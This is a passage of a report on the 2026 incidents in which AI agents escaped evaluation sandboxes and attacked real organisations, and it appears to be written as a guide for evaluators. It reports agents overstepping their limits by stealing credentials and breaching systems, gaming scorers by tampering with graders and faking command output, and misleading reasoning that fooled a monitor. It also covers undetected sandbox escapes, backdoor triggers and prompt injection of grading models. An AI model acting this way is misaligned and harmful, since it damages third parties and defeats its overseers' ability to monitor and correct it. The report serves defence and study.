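A live check examines an agent's command before the command runs, so it can prevent harm as well as report it. After its incidents, Anthropic built a classifier that looks for aggressive attempts to probe or escape a test environment, and for unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks any command it flags, ends the task and alerts a person.

OpenAI offers a similar check in Codex, its programming product, where a second model reviews commands that need extra permissions. This reviewer was not running during the evaluation, but in preliminary experiments OpenAI found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each July run the company tested.

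A live check may miss an attack made of steps that look harmless individually. Opening an email account, registering with a software library and uploading a package are ordinary steps for a programmer, but Mythos 5 took them to attack someone. The check can also misjudge a command that starts a long program, because the harmful part may come later. The check also has to be quick, because the agent waits for it at every step.

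### Monitors that read the reasoning

A third kind of monitor reads the reasoning a model writes while it works, often called its chain of thought. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) say in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that language models now commonly review an agent's actions, its reasoning or both. Reasoning can reveal a plan before the agent acts on it and show whether a suspicious command was deliberate.

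OpenAI's agents were often very open in their reasoning. Some tried to hide cheating from the automatic scorer by erasing or altering records of their work, and wrote that they meant to deceive it. None of the attempts OpenAI found changed the logs its monitors read.

But written reasoning is incomplete and can mislead a monitor. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something is wrong. Anthropic found an example in its own incidents.

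### Anthropic's test of its monitors

Anthropic ran four monitors over the transcripts of three of its incidents to see which would have caught them. Three were the new live classifier, the cyber classifiers that protect its released models, and auto mode, a Claude Code feature that reviews an agent's actions before they run. The fourth was an offline monitor, which reads transcripts after the event and is meant mainly to catch sabotage, but also unusually reckless actions like these.

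Anthropic says that the new live classifier caught the behaviour reliably, but it published no detection rate with that finding. It did give rates for the others:

| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers, shown only the actions | Flagged over 40% of turns | Flagged over 40% of turns | Flagged over 40% of turns |
| Auto mode | Denied 66% of actions | Denied 55% | Denied 7% |
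| Offline monitor with the reasoning | Flagged about 1% of actions | Flagged about 50% during the attack | Caught the incident |
| Offline monitor without the reasoning | Flagged about 50% | – | Flagged nothing |

The offline monitor would probably have missed the Mythos 5 case, the one that worried Anthropic most. Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitor to treat the activity as permitted. When the researchers removed Mythos 5's reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

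Removing the reasoning had the opposite effect for the internal research model. The monitor caught that case only because the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that it had done harm, which was not obvious from the commands and results alone. An evaluator could run the same monitor twice, with and without the reasoning, and investigate if either version raises an alarm. This would cost more and produce more false alarms, but together the two versions would have caught both cases.

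The cyber classifiers' success is of limited use, because they would have stopped a properly contained test just as quickly. When given the whole transcript, they flagged it within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described a hacking exercise. Anthropic uses neither these classifiers nor auto mode in cybersecurity evaluations, because both flag too much.

Auto mode's rate for the internal research model may have been low because auto mode had been told not to block intended capture-the-flag activity. Anthropic suspects that the attack looked too much like an ordinary exercise. A monitor for a hacking test would do better with a list of the machines the model may attack than with a general instruction to allow hacking.

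Anthropic also tested what happened after auto mode blocked an action. Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack on the real company. Mythos 5 often tried a similar action and was blocked again, but it made only simple changes and did not attack the monitor. In the product, auto mode prompts the user after three denials in a row. Nobody may be there to answer during an overnight test, so repeated denials should end the run.

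Anthropic built the new live classifier in response to these incidents and then tested it on them, so the result may overstate how well it would perform on an unfamiliar kind of attack. Anthropic says it is making the offline monitor more resistant to biased reasoning and has added another to detect incidents like these.

### OpenAI's claim about its new system

Before July, OpenAI monitored its models' reasoning mainly when staff used them for programming. It has since extended this monitoring to training and evaluation runs of its most advanced models, and aims to cover every run in which a model has tools. OpenAI says that if the present system had been running in July, it would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face.

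This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing and had reached the internet three days before the breach. But it is a judgement in hindsight, because OpenAI expanded the system after studying the attack and so knew what kind of behaviour to look for. OpenAI also did not say how many false alarms the system would have raised in the same period, which would affect how seriously staff took a real alarm.

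A page might not have stopped the attack either. In June, staff received an alert, investigated it correctly and let the evaluation continue. A page in July would have stopped the attack only if the person who received it had decided differently. In October, METR reported gaps in the monitoring that OpenAI used for its internal agents in July.

### Who may stop a run

OpenAI's monitors should now notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of detecting something concerning. The most serious alerts page someone at any hour, and that person may end the experiment. OpenAI now expects the safety, security and research teams to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

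Under the new rule, on-call staff need a reason to let a run continue, whereas in June they apparently needed one to stop the evaluation. The new default is safer when nobody yet understands what the agents are doing. It also protects a junior employee who stops an expensive run at night and turns out to be wrong.

The two 30-minute periods could add up to an hour between detection and a pause. On 19 July, a pause within an hour would have prevented some of the damage, because the agents read the company's secrets 2 hours and 40 minutes after the alert. But an hour would not always be fast enough. On 11 July, agents posted Hugging Face's credentials to the message board 26 minutes after first extracting secrets from one of its servers.

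An automatic stop avoids this delay. Anthropic's live classifier ends the task before a person has looked at it. As of its August technical report, OpenAI was still building a system to end an evaluation if the people paged did not respond. A developer can use automatic stops for clear violations and leave doubtful ones to people.

Ending a single run may not be enough, because anything the agent has started on another machine can keep working. After the July attacks, OpenAI's responders had to shut down six sets of containers that agents had created, disable 311 message-board repositories and delete 22 administrator accounts. Staff also have to find every copy of the model. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the internal model's family, but on 29 July it found another version still running. The company is now developing tools to stop every run of a particular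 model or task at once.

An outside tester needs the authority to stop a run without first asking the developer that commissioned the test. Testers often have only a few days, and stopping a run may delay their results, so they are more likely to wait if their contract is vague about this authority.

### The cost of false alarms

An automatic stop has to be very accurate because an agent takes many actions. Suppose a live check wrongly flags one harmless action in 1,000 and ends the run at the first flag. If the errors are independent, a harmless run of 2,000 actions, about the length of Opus 4.7's, would have an 86% chance of ending early. To reduce that chance to 2%, the check could wrongly flag only one harmless action in 100,000.

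False stops can also make a model look less capable than it is, because an agent that was about to find the flag will appear to have failed. The evaluator should record these runs as interrupted and repeat them. If one model triggers more false stops than another, counting interruptions as failures will bias the comparison against that model.

Reviewing alarms takes time even if the run continues. If a monitor had wrongly flagged 1% of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's July search, staff would have had to review about 1,400 false alarms alongside six real cases. At half an hour each, the false alarms would have taken about 700 hours. Anthropic's offline monitor reduces this work with a second stage that filters what the first one flags.

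People who see many false alarms may also start to dismiss real ones. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes done this when its monitors flagged training environments, so some faulty environments stayed in use longer than they should have. The company is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

Good containment makes alarms easier to judge. Nothing in the fictional shipping company's range needs to contact the internet, so the software can automatically stop every run on that range after any successful outside connection, with little risk of a mistake. With open internet access, a monitor would have to judge every connection by its purpose. If the model tries to reach a machine that is not on the permitted list, the software can end that run alone. If the model's reasoning is suspicious but its actions are permitted, the software can pause the virtual machine and page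 someone, who can resume the run if the alarm is false.

UK AISI had real-time monitoring by October. An evaluator can test such a system by planting harmless violations in a few practice runs without telling the people on call. This tests whether the monitor works and how quickly they respond.

### Models that are harder to monitor

Monitors may become less effective as models improve. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. In the technical report behind it, Taylor and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than they expected.

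Monitoring a model's reasoning depends partly on the model needing to write it down. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The limit for models tested earlier was about six minutes. A model that can reason this much without writing may also be able to plan part of an attack without leaving any reasoning for a monitor to read.

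Recent models are also better at leaving particular subjects out of their reasoning when told to, though they still struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions, so the result doesn't show how often models hide things without being told to.

In another experiment, AISI had models try to leave a simulated sandbox while a monitor read their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The 45% figure is more relevant to an evaluator whose model has lost its reluctance to attack. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off.

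Models may also behave differently if they think they are being watched. 凤凰网 reports that in 96% of runs in one test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, and that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told about a monitor. Announcing a monitor might discourage misconduct but could also remove some of the evidence the monitor needs.

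Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that AI companies moved quickly to lock down their systems after the summer's incidents, but that their ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what models can do. AISI's results support the claim about detection, although its monitor caught nearly every escape that required the most complicated actions. A stronger sandbox therefore also helps the monitor, because an agent has to do more to escape and the monitor is more likely to notice the attempt.

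## Reading results and inspecting the model afterwards

When a run ends, the evaluator has a score, a transcript and whatever files the agent left behind. The agent wrote or influenced all of them, so the evaluator should treat them as cautiously as a file from a stranger. The agent's reasoning can persuade a monitor during the run, or a person or program that reads the transcript weeks later.

### What a transcript can contain

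The transcript of a hacking test may contain working malware, because the task was to write it. It may also contain passwords and access keys. Some of these are part of the exercise, but in the 2026 incidents others came from real companies. Anyone who copies the transcript to a shared folder also copies the malware and credentials there.

The attack on Hugging Face also left such material in public. HiddenLayer's *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion* draws on more than 500 items the attackers placed in public repositories. According to *Further public evidence of the OpenAI HuggingFace attack*, a repository called hub-stats automatically captured some of the malicious payloads, so people could have downloaded them without knowing. The investigators also found access keys that were still public and worked with Hugging Face to remove them.

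METR faced the same problem on a larger scale. It identified at least 5,855 files, most of them compressed archives, that agents had posted to their message board in pieces. The investigators decoded 4,489 of them but ran or inspected far fewer.

A transcript viewer should display everything as plain text. If it treats the transcript as a web page, it might run a script in it or load an image from an address the agent chose, which would reveal that somebody is reading. Evaluators should open files from the run on a disposable machine with no network connection. Before sharing a transcript more widely, they can use a program to substitute a label for anything that looks like a key. The owner of a real key still has to cancel it, because copies may exist elsewhere. The evaluator should keep the original transcript in restricted storage, since investigators may later need to know which key an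 agent used.

### Prompt injection and misled graders

Prompt injection is an attack that puts instructions in text a model will read, such as a web page or a transcript, so that the model follows them. It works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text. The agent in AISI's incident tried it on other people's coding tools. A transcript can also contain an injection that affects the model grading it, such as a line of program output with an instruction to award full marks. This can happen without the agent intending it, if the agent opened a hostile web page and the page's text became part of the transcript.

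*Hidden in Memory* (2026) examines a delayed form of the attack, in which hostile text in a document corrupts an agent's long-term memory. In every vulnerable model, the hostile passage received more attention relative to the rest of the document when the attack succeeded. Attention is the mechanism by which a model weighs the parts of its input. A detector based on this pattern could require little compute, but evaluators could use it only if they had access to the internals of the model reading the document.

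Evaluators increasingly rely on models to read transcripts. Hugging Face said it had analyzed the July intrusion largely with its own AI, and METR used about $400,000 of free model access in six days. One of the agents METR studied had submitted a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository under a harmless description. The model that reviewed the transcript did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second reviewing model then suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents had approved the change. A transcript can therefore mislead a model grading it even when it contains no instructions to that model.

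A model that grades transcripts should have no tools, passwords or network access, so that misleading text in a transcript can cause nothing worse than a wrong grade. Evaluators can also limit the model's output to a score and a few quotations, which a person can check against the transcript. That person should read some transcripts that the model graded as harmless as well as those it flagged.

### Tampering with graders and records

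To hide their cheating, agents at OpenAI tried to put malicious code into the grader's container, print text that would mislead the grader, and alter their own records. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed to manipulate tool records affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately receive. It found little evidence that agents tried to deceive human reviewers.

METR found that agents had faked command results in at least 96 transcripts. In one case, a command that should have printed "REAL" appeared to return "SPOOFTEST". This probably doesn't contradict OpenAI's statement, although it seems to, because METR never saw an agent succeed in editing a stored entry. The agents had instead caused false results to be recorded in the first place, so a log that nobody had altered could still be wrong about what a command did.

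All the fakes METR found were small, obvious tests, and the preparations for them were visible in the transcripts. METR's search missed some fakes, including one by the agent that started the main message board, and a better fake would be harder to find. METR also could not rule out later editing, because OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the cluster it ran on. METR thinks it unlikely that they changed the copy in any way that mattered.

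The agents did not need to fake anything. Within four hours, they had found their way of generating flags, according to Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, one of the three investigators. A flag generated that way would have earned full marks, because OpenAI did not check where it came from. An evaluator who looked only at the scores would have credited the model with solving impossible tasks.

In training, an agent did benefit from a similar gap. It had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but it gained access to the hidden program and copied it exactly, and the training software rewarded the agent.

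A new random flag for every run would defeat any formula for predicting flags. A stronger check is to replay the agent's attack on a fresh copy of the target, using a machine the agent has never touched. The evaluator should first compare the target's hash with the original's, because agents at OpenAI also planted an altered copy of a trusted test image in the package store. OpenAI found no evidence that any run had used the altered copy.

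Evaluators also need a second record, such as a network gateway log, kept in append-only storage that the agent cannot reach. If the transcript shows a command that did nothing while the gateway recorded a large upload, someone should examine the run by hand. A gap in the transcript is weaker evidence of tampering than a mismatch like this, since most of METR's transcripts were missing a little of the agent's activity, partly because containers had reset.

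### Behaviour hidden in the weights

Safely loaded weights run no code of their own, but someone may have trained the model to behave normally until a certain phrase or date appears in its input. Researchers call the hidden behaviour a backdoor and the phrase or date its trigger.

In 2024, Anthropic researchers built models of this kind and called them sleeper agents. One behaved normally when its input gave the year as 2023 and misbehaved when the input gave it as 2024. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) notes that several kinds of safety training failed to remove such behaviour.

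A follow-up in the same year trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on the model's internal activity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that the probe identified triggered behaviour with an AUROC above 99%, meaning it would rank a triggering input above an ordinary one more than 99% of the time, even though its training examples contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. However, a probe recognises the behaviour only when a trigger is present, and an evaluator testing an unfamiliar model doesn't know what trigger to type.

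Researchers in 2026 have tried to find the trigger itself. Backdoored models tend to repeat fragments of the data that installed the backdoor, so Microsoft's scanner searches those fragments for phrases that draw unusual attention from the model and make its output unusually predictable. Part of a trigger is often enough to set off the behaviour, which makes the search easier.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, avoids running the suspect model at all. The method needs the trusted model from which somebody made the suspect by further training, known as fine-tuning. It has three steps:

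1. Subtract the trusted model's weights from the suspect's, which leaves only what the fine-tuning changed.
2. Measure how strongly that change acts on each word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary.
3. Compare the results with those for a few harmless fine-tuned versions of the same model, and pick the item that stands out most.

For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 candidates.

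In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) looked for the harmful action instead. They trained agents to work normally until the system date reached 2026, and from then on to upload the user's credentials while doing the requested work. The upload occurred in at least 99.6% of triggered requests, and at standard settings the agents never mentioned it in their replies. The researchers' monitor judges each tool call before it runs, without access to the model's weights.

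The table compares the three methods. The scanner's error rates come from *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*.

| Method | What it found | False alarms | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | 36 of 41 backdoored models | 0 of 13 clean models | Works best if the trigger produces a fixed response |
| Khilar's weight analysis | Part of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors | 0 of 6 clean models | Tested only on small models |
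| Pallakonda and colleagues' monitor | Every malicious call | 1.73% of legitimate calls | Every malicious call was the same |

The false-alarm figures for the first two methods are less impressive than they look. A scanner that wrongly flagged one in five clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. The monitor's rate is better established, but at that rate it would raise about 17 false alarms in 1,000 legitimate calls.

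Attackers can also adapt to the method. Khilar built two attacks that took it into account, and the method then found none of the triggers in the 16 models tested with the first attack or the eight tested with the second. The second attack left the backdoor fully effective.

Ordinary tests may not reveal a backdoor. The larger of Pallakonda and colleagues' two backdoored models averaged within 0.6 percentage points of the original on 18 standard benchmarks. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* found that some techniques could flag altered models, but none reliably revealed the backdoor. A search was likely to turn up jailbreaks instead, which are prompts that get past a model's safety training. Finding a prompt that makes a model misbehave therefore doesn't show that anyone tampered with the model.

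A partial result can still be useful. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test on a reconstructed sleeper agent whose trigger was based on the word "deployment". The method ranked related phrases first, although none of them set off the behaviour. A person could then try variations on those phrases.

Trying a suspected trigger can cause the harm it is meant to reveal. An evaluator should run the test in a sandbox with no network connection and only fake credentials, and should vary both the wording of the prompt and the date given to the model. If nothing happens, the model may still have a trigger that nobody thought to try.

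The tools for inspecting a model need checking too. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that breaks a model's internal activity into parts that people may be able to interpret. *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) considers an attacker who cannot change the language model and alters only one sparse autoencoder attached to it. Evaluators who download these tools should check where they came from and compare the model's answers with and without the tool attached.

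### The people who read the material

Red-teamers try to provoke harmful output from a model, often by playing someone malicious. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) argues that this work can be harder on them than reviewing existing content, because they help create the disturbing material. The paper cites interviews in which red-teamers described poor sleep, intrusive thoughts and moral injury (guilt or shame from acting against one's own beliefs).

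People may feel distress even when they know they are dealing with a machine. Pendse and colleagues describe an experiment in which people gave electric shocks to a virtual learner. The participants knew that the learner wasn't real but showed physical signs of stress, even when it communicated only by text. In a survey of 188 content moderators, those who saw distressing material more often reported more lasting distress, though this doesn't prove that the material caused it. Red-teamers in a study by Anthropic, however, felt positive about their tasks.

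*Organization Matters* (2025), a qualitative study of red teams, found that most companies offered no formal psychological support, so colleagues helped one another or endured the work silently. The strain was worst for people who worked with images and video. In one case, managers moved the testing of pornographic content from men to women because they thought it was damaging the men's health.

*Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) notes that there is little research on red-teamers' mental health or on how the risk varies with the severity of the content. Employers can't determine from the existing studies how many hours are safe. The studies also mostly concern hateful, violent or sexual material, so they apply less directly to people who read hacking transcripts.

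The evidence still justifies simple precautions. Employers can tell reviewers what they will see before they agree to the work, let them refuse without penalty, and rotate them to other tasks before they ask. Professional support should cover contractors, who may have no health benefits through the company. Confidentiality agreements can stop reviewers from talking about their work, so the employer should name a counsellor they may speak to freely.

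### Hazardous biological and chemical answers

Reviewers can cause harm by letting a dangerous answer spread, even if reading it doesn't distress them. When a test measures whether a model can help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, some of the model's answers may be correct. Grading makes the answers more dangerous, because an expert's marks and corrections show which instructions would work. Graded answers therefore need tighter protection than raw ones.

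Only named people should have access to the model's answers, and each person should see only what their job requires. A manager deciding whether to release the model needs the score and a general description of the risk. An expert who checks one step of a procedure may not need to see the others. The evaluator can keep the answers in a separate encrypted store that records every access, keep them out of email and ordinary backups, and delete them on a fixed date unless somebody justifies keeping them. Published results can give overall scores without quoting the answers.

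Secrecy makes mistakes harder to find, because outside researchers can't check the grades. To help find them, a second authorised expert can grade a sample without seeing the first expert's marks.

Using a model to grade the answers means fewer people read them, but it may send the text to another company's servers. The grading model's safeguards may also block the work. METR had this problem with hacking transcripts until OpenAI let it use GPT-5.6 Sol without cyber classifiers. An evaluator who makes a similar arrangement for biology has a second unfiltered model to contain, and should run it in an environment that the hazardous answers cannot leave.

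## Responding to an incident and assigning responsibility

An evaluator who learns that an agent has reached a real system has to stop the harm, keep the evidence and warn the people affected, usually before anyone knows exactly what happened. The 2026 incidents suggest this order:

1. Stop every related run. On 23 July, Anthropic found transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet. It stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day, before it had confirmed any break-in.
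2. Isolate the machines. On 28 July, AISI cut off the affected machines and disabled its own staff's access to the most capable models.
3. Preserve the records before rebuilding anything. On 5 July, OpenAI saved the storage of its compromised package store, then replaced the store.
4. Revoke credentials. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored on another company's service, and contacted Hugging Face to have them replaced.
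5. Remove what the agents left on outside services. By 4 August, AISI and GitHub had together removed the material that agents had left there.
6. Notify those affected. On 27 July, Anthropic contacted Irregular and the victims it had identified, although three days later it had still not managed to reach one of them.
7. Search past runs. On 4 August, AISI said that it was auditing earlier evaluations for similar behaviour.
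8. Publish. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack, a day after discovering it.

These steps overlap in practice. Often only the owner of a stolen credential can cancel it, so the evaluator has to contact the owner during the investigation. Early contact can also help the investigation. OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, asking whether its own data was safe. Three days later, it asked about the credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the attack. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's package server in its investigation. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) discusses this exchange.

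An evaluator who logs in with a password that an agent stole, even to clean up, is again using the account without permission. It is safer to ask the service to remove the files, and to save a copy first as evidence.

When an outside firm runs the test, the model's developer also needs to know about an incident quickly, since other testers may be using the same model. AISI reported GPT-5.6 Sol's actions to OpenAI on 3 August, six days after its alarm and a day before it published. Irregular reported its own incident to OpenAI on 29 July. OpenAI has since said it will review how its testers report incidents. A contract could require testers to notify the developer within a set number of hours.

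### What the three organisations disclosed

| Organisation | Found the evidence | Told those affected | First public account | Later additions and corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 20 July | 20 July (Hugging Face) | 21 July | Earlier warnings, accounts on four other services, the attack on its own systems |
| Anthropic | 23–24 July | From 27 July | 30 July | A fourth incident, a deleted user account, more blame on the models |
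| AISI | 28 July | By 4 August | 4 August | A study of Mythos 5's reasoning |

OpenAI was the fastest to publish after learning of its role, but its first account left out a lot. Bailey (2026), in *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company*, asked when the company had first learned of the escape, how long the agents had been loose and whether they had attacked anyone else. In its August report, OpenAI answered most of these questions and disclosed the warning signs of May and June, which were the main point of Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

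Some of OpenAI's early statements were accurate but easy to misread. In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) said that its security team had discovered the "anomalous activity" internally. The August report shows that the alert behind this discovery concerned a later attack on OpenAI's own systems. On 28 July, OpenAI added that no model planned for upcoming release was involved in exploiting Hugging Face. According to the August report, the separate attack on OpenAI's systems did involve a model from the same family as Astra, OpenAI's next release.

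Anthropic had to correct its interpretation as well as its facts. In July, it was somewhat encouraged that its internal research model had stopped once it recognised that its target was real. When Anthropic later replayed the run, the model kept attacking in most replays, so the company now thinks the model may have stopped by luck. An early disclosure can safely give dates, targets and known damage, but explanations of a model's behaviour need more time.

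Outsiders depend on these accounts because the developer or tester holds most of the evidence. The US law firm Lowenstein Sandler noted that companies had reviewed their own records only after an outside event prompted them. It also wrote that the victims had not detected the activity themselves. That was true of the two organisations Anthropic had reached by 30 July, but Hugging Face detected and stopped its attacker without OpenAI's help.

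### When several parties share the blame

The company that Opus 4.7 attacked could make a case against both Irregular and Anthropic. Irregular chose the clashing name and ran the open environment. Anthropic supplied a prompt that set no limits and the model without its cyber safeguards.

The victim probably had no contract with either, so its most obvious claim would be for negligence. In the United States and the United Kingdom, it would generally have to show that the defendant owed it a duty of care, breached that duty and caused the loss. Courts in both countries are often reluctant to compensate purely financial losses, which could exclude much of the cost of investigating a break-in.

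The UK law firm Mishcon de Reya pointed out in *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) that after the summer of 2026, an evaluator will find it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen such an attack. Published precautions, such as Anthropic's requirements for outside testers, could also help a court decide what reasonable care involves.

A contract between developer and tester can settle which of them ultimately pays, but it cannot take away the victim's claim. Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the repairs as if it alone were responsible. The statement describes how it plans to fix the problem and is not an admission of legal liability.

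Causation can be harder to prove when agents use one another's work. During AISI's test, GPT-5.6 Sol reused a GitHub access token that another developer's agent had left publicly accessible. If this had damaged someone's account, the victim would have had to work out how much each model, each developer and AISI had contributed. A defendant could also blame the victim's security, such as an application that required no login.

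Breach of a platform's terms may be easier to prove, since the platform would not need to show what the model intended. GitHub confirmed that the agents' actions at AISI had violated its terms of service, and Lowenstein Sandler suggested that breach of contract might be the most immediate legal claim in such a case. But the claim belongs to the platform and does little for a volunteer whom an agent deceived.

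### Computer-misuse law and intent

A person who knowingly used a previously unknown flaw to enter another organisation's systems would commit a crime in the United States, according to Alston & Bird (2026), another US law firm. It's much less clear who, if anyone, commits a crime when an agent enters those systems and its operators wanted it to stay in a sandbox.

The main US law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which makes it an offence to intentionally access a protected computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. A second provision makes it an offence to intentionally gain unauthorised access and recklessly cause damage as a result. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) argue in *AI Gone Rogue* that a company could be liable under the second provision if it switches off a hacking model's safeguards and leaves the model a route to the internet.

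This argument is incomplete because the provision requires intentional access as well as recklessness about the damage. OpenAI's staff may have been careless about containment without intending any access to Hugging Face. A prosecutor would have to persuade a court to treat the agent's intention as the company's, or to infer intent from the decision to run the test.

The two precedents that Cohen and colleagues cite don't close the gap:

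- In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of a man whose self-copying program had spread through university, government and military computers. He had not meant to cause the damage, but he had written the program to enter other people's machines.
- In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a court let a claim proceed over a remote software update that damaged a car's system. Porsche had meant the update to reach the car.

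In each case, a person or company had chosen to reach the affected computers. An evaluator who knowingly gives an agent open internet access and tells it to attack whatever it finds would be closer to these cases than one who believes the network is closed. A prompt that permitted an attack does not help much, because the evaluator cannot authorise access to someone else's computer.

The CFAA also lets victims sue, but they must show that someone violated the Act, so the same problem of intent arises. The Act expressly bars such suits for negligent software design. A victim who can prove only carelessness would therefore have to rely on ordinary negligence law.

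In June 2026, an executive order directed the US attorney general to prioritise CFAA cases against people who use AI for illegal access. Cohen and colleagues say that companies may now face legal exposure that did not exist a few months earlier. The order may make prosecution more likely, but it doesn't change what a prosecutor has to prove.

They advise companies to record each decision to reduce safeguards, including who approved it, the risk assessment and the containment. Such a record can help rebut a charge of recklessness. It could also hurt the company if it shows that staff knew about a danger and carried on, as OpenAI's on-call staff did in June.

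In the United Kingdom, the basic offence under section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires intent to secure unauthorised access. Mishcon de Reya doubted OpenAI's conduct would qualify, and saw a possible gap in the law for people who negligently or recklessly release a harmful system. Section 3 of the Act does cover recklessness about impairing a computer, but only if the person knows the act is unauthorised. An evaluator who wrongly believes the agent is attacking a simulation lacks that knowledge.

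According to Cohen and colleagues, no court had decided as of August how to measure intent when an AI system carries out an intrusion. Courts have also not decided how to divide blame for an agent's actions between its developer and an outside tester. The lawyers' analyses are therefore predictions, from firms that sell advice on the subject.

### Legal risks in the testing itself

Evaluators can face legal trouble even when nothing escapes. A researcher who tests a commercial chatbot without the developer's permission may be trying to defeat its safeguards, which the terms of use often forbid. *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?* (Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar) discusses a 2024 proposal by 23 AI experts to protect people who test AI systems in good faith. The experts worried about how the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and similar laws apply to such work.

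An evaluator who tests whether a model will produce child sexual abuse imagery risks committing a crime in the United Kingdom, where making or possessing such an image is illegal and testing is no general excuse. In November 2025, the UK government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations to carry out these tests. The amendment would not protect anyone without authorisation, whatever their motive. Before starting, an evaluator needs legal confirmation that the provision is in force and that an authorisation covers both the organisation and the planned test.

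### Which incidents developers must report

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers of the most powerful models must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The law recognises four kinds:

- Someone accesses, changes or steals a model's weights without permission, and this results in death or injury.
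- Harm results from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.

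None of the 2026 test incidents is known to have killed or injured anyone, so only the fourth category could plausibly apply. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The exclusion looks too narrow to cover OpenAI's benchmark, which was designed to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI. But some of OpenAI's agents tried to hide their cheating from the scorer.

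OpenAI could still argue that its agents never altered the logs its monitors read, and that the attack was far from catastrophic as the law defines it. Bailey concluded that the frontier AI laws of California, Illinois and New York did not require a report of the incident. That is probably right, at least for California, although the fourth category leaves some room for argument.

SB 53's reporting duty applies to developers, not to outside testers like Irregular or government bodies like AISI. Developers must report to the state but don't have to inform the public. KQED contrasts this with California's data-breach law, which requires a hacked company to disclose the breach. A company hacked by an AI agent may therefore have to disclose the incident publicly when the agent's developer does not.

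The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents without undue delay. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; and breaches of fundamental-rights law, so the theft of a database might not qualify. The code of practice that accompanies the Act specifically covers serious cybersecurity breaches. Signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, should report such a breach within five days of learning that their model was involved.

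The Hugging Face attack fits that description well. If the code applied, OpenAI's initial report was due by 25 July and Anthropic's first on about 29 July. But the Act generally exempts research and testing on a model before it reaches the market. OpenAI could rely on this exemption for its internal prototype, and Anthropic for evaluations it ran before release. OpenAI's case for the exemption is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model that also took part. KQED reported that OpenAI told Bloomberg it had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities.

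US lawmakers have pressed for more. Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI a letter with 16 questions about the attack and the company's response, with answers due by 1 October, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. In September, lawmakers from California, New York and Illinois called for an industry-wide safety pact, KTVU reported in *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). Under the newest federal measure, which is voluntary, six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026).

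### METR's list of incidents

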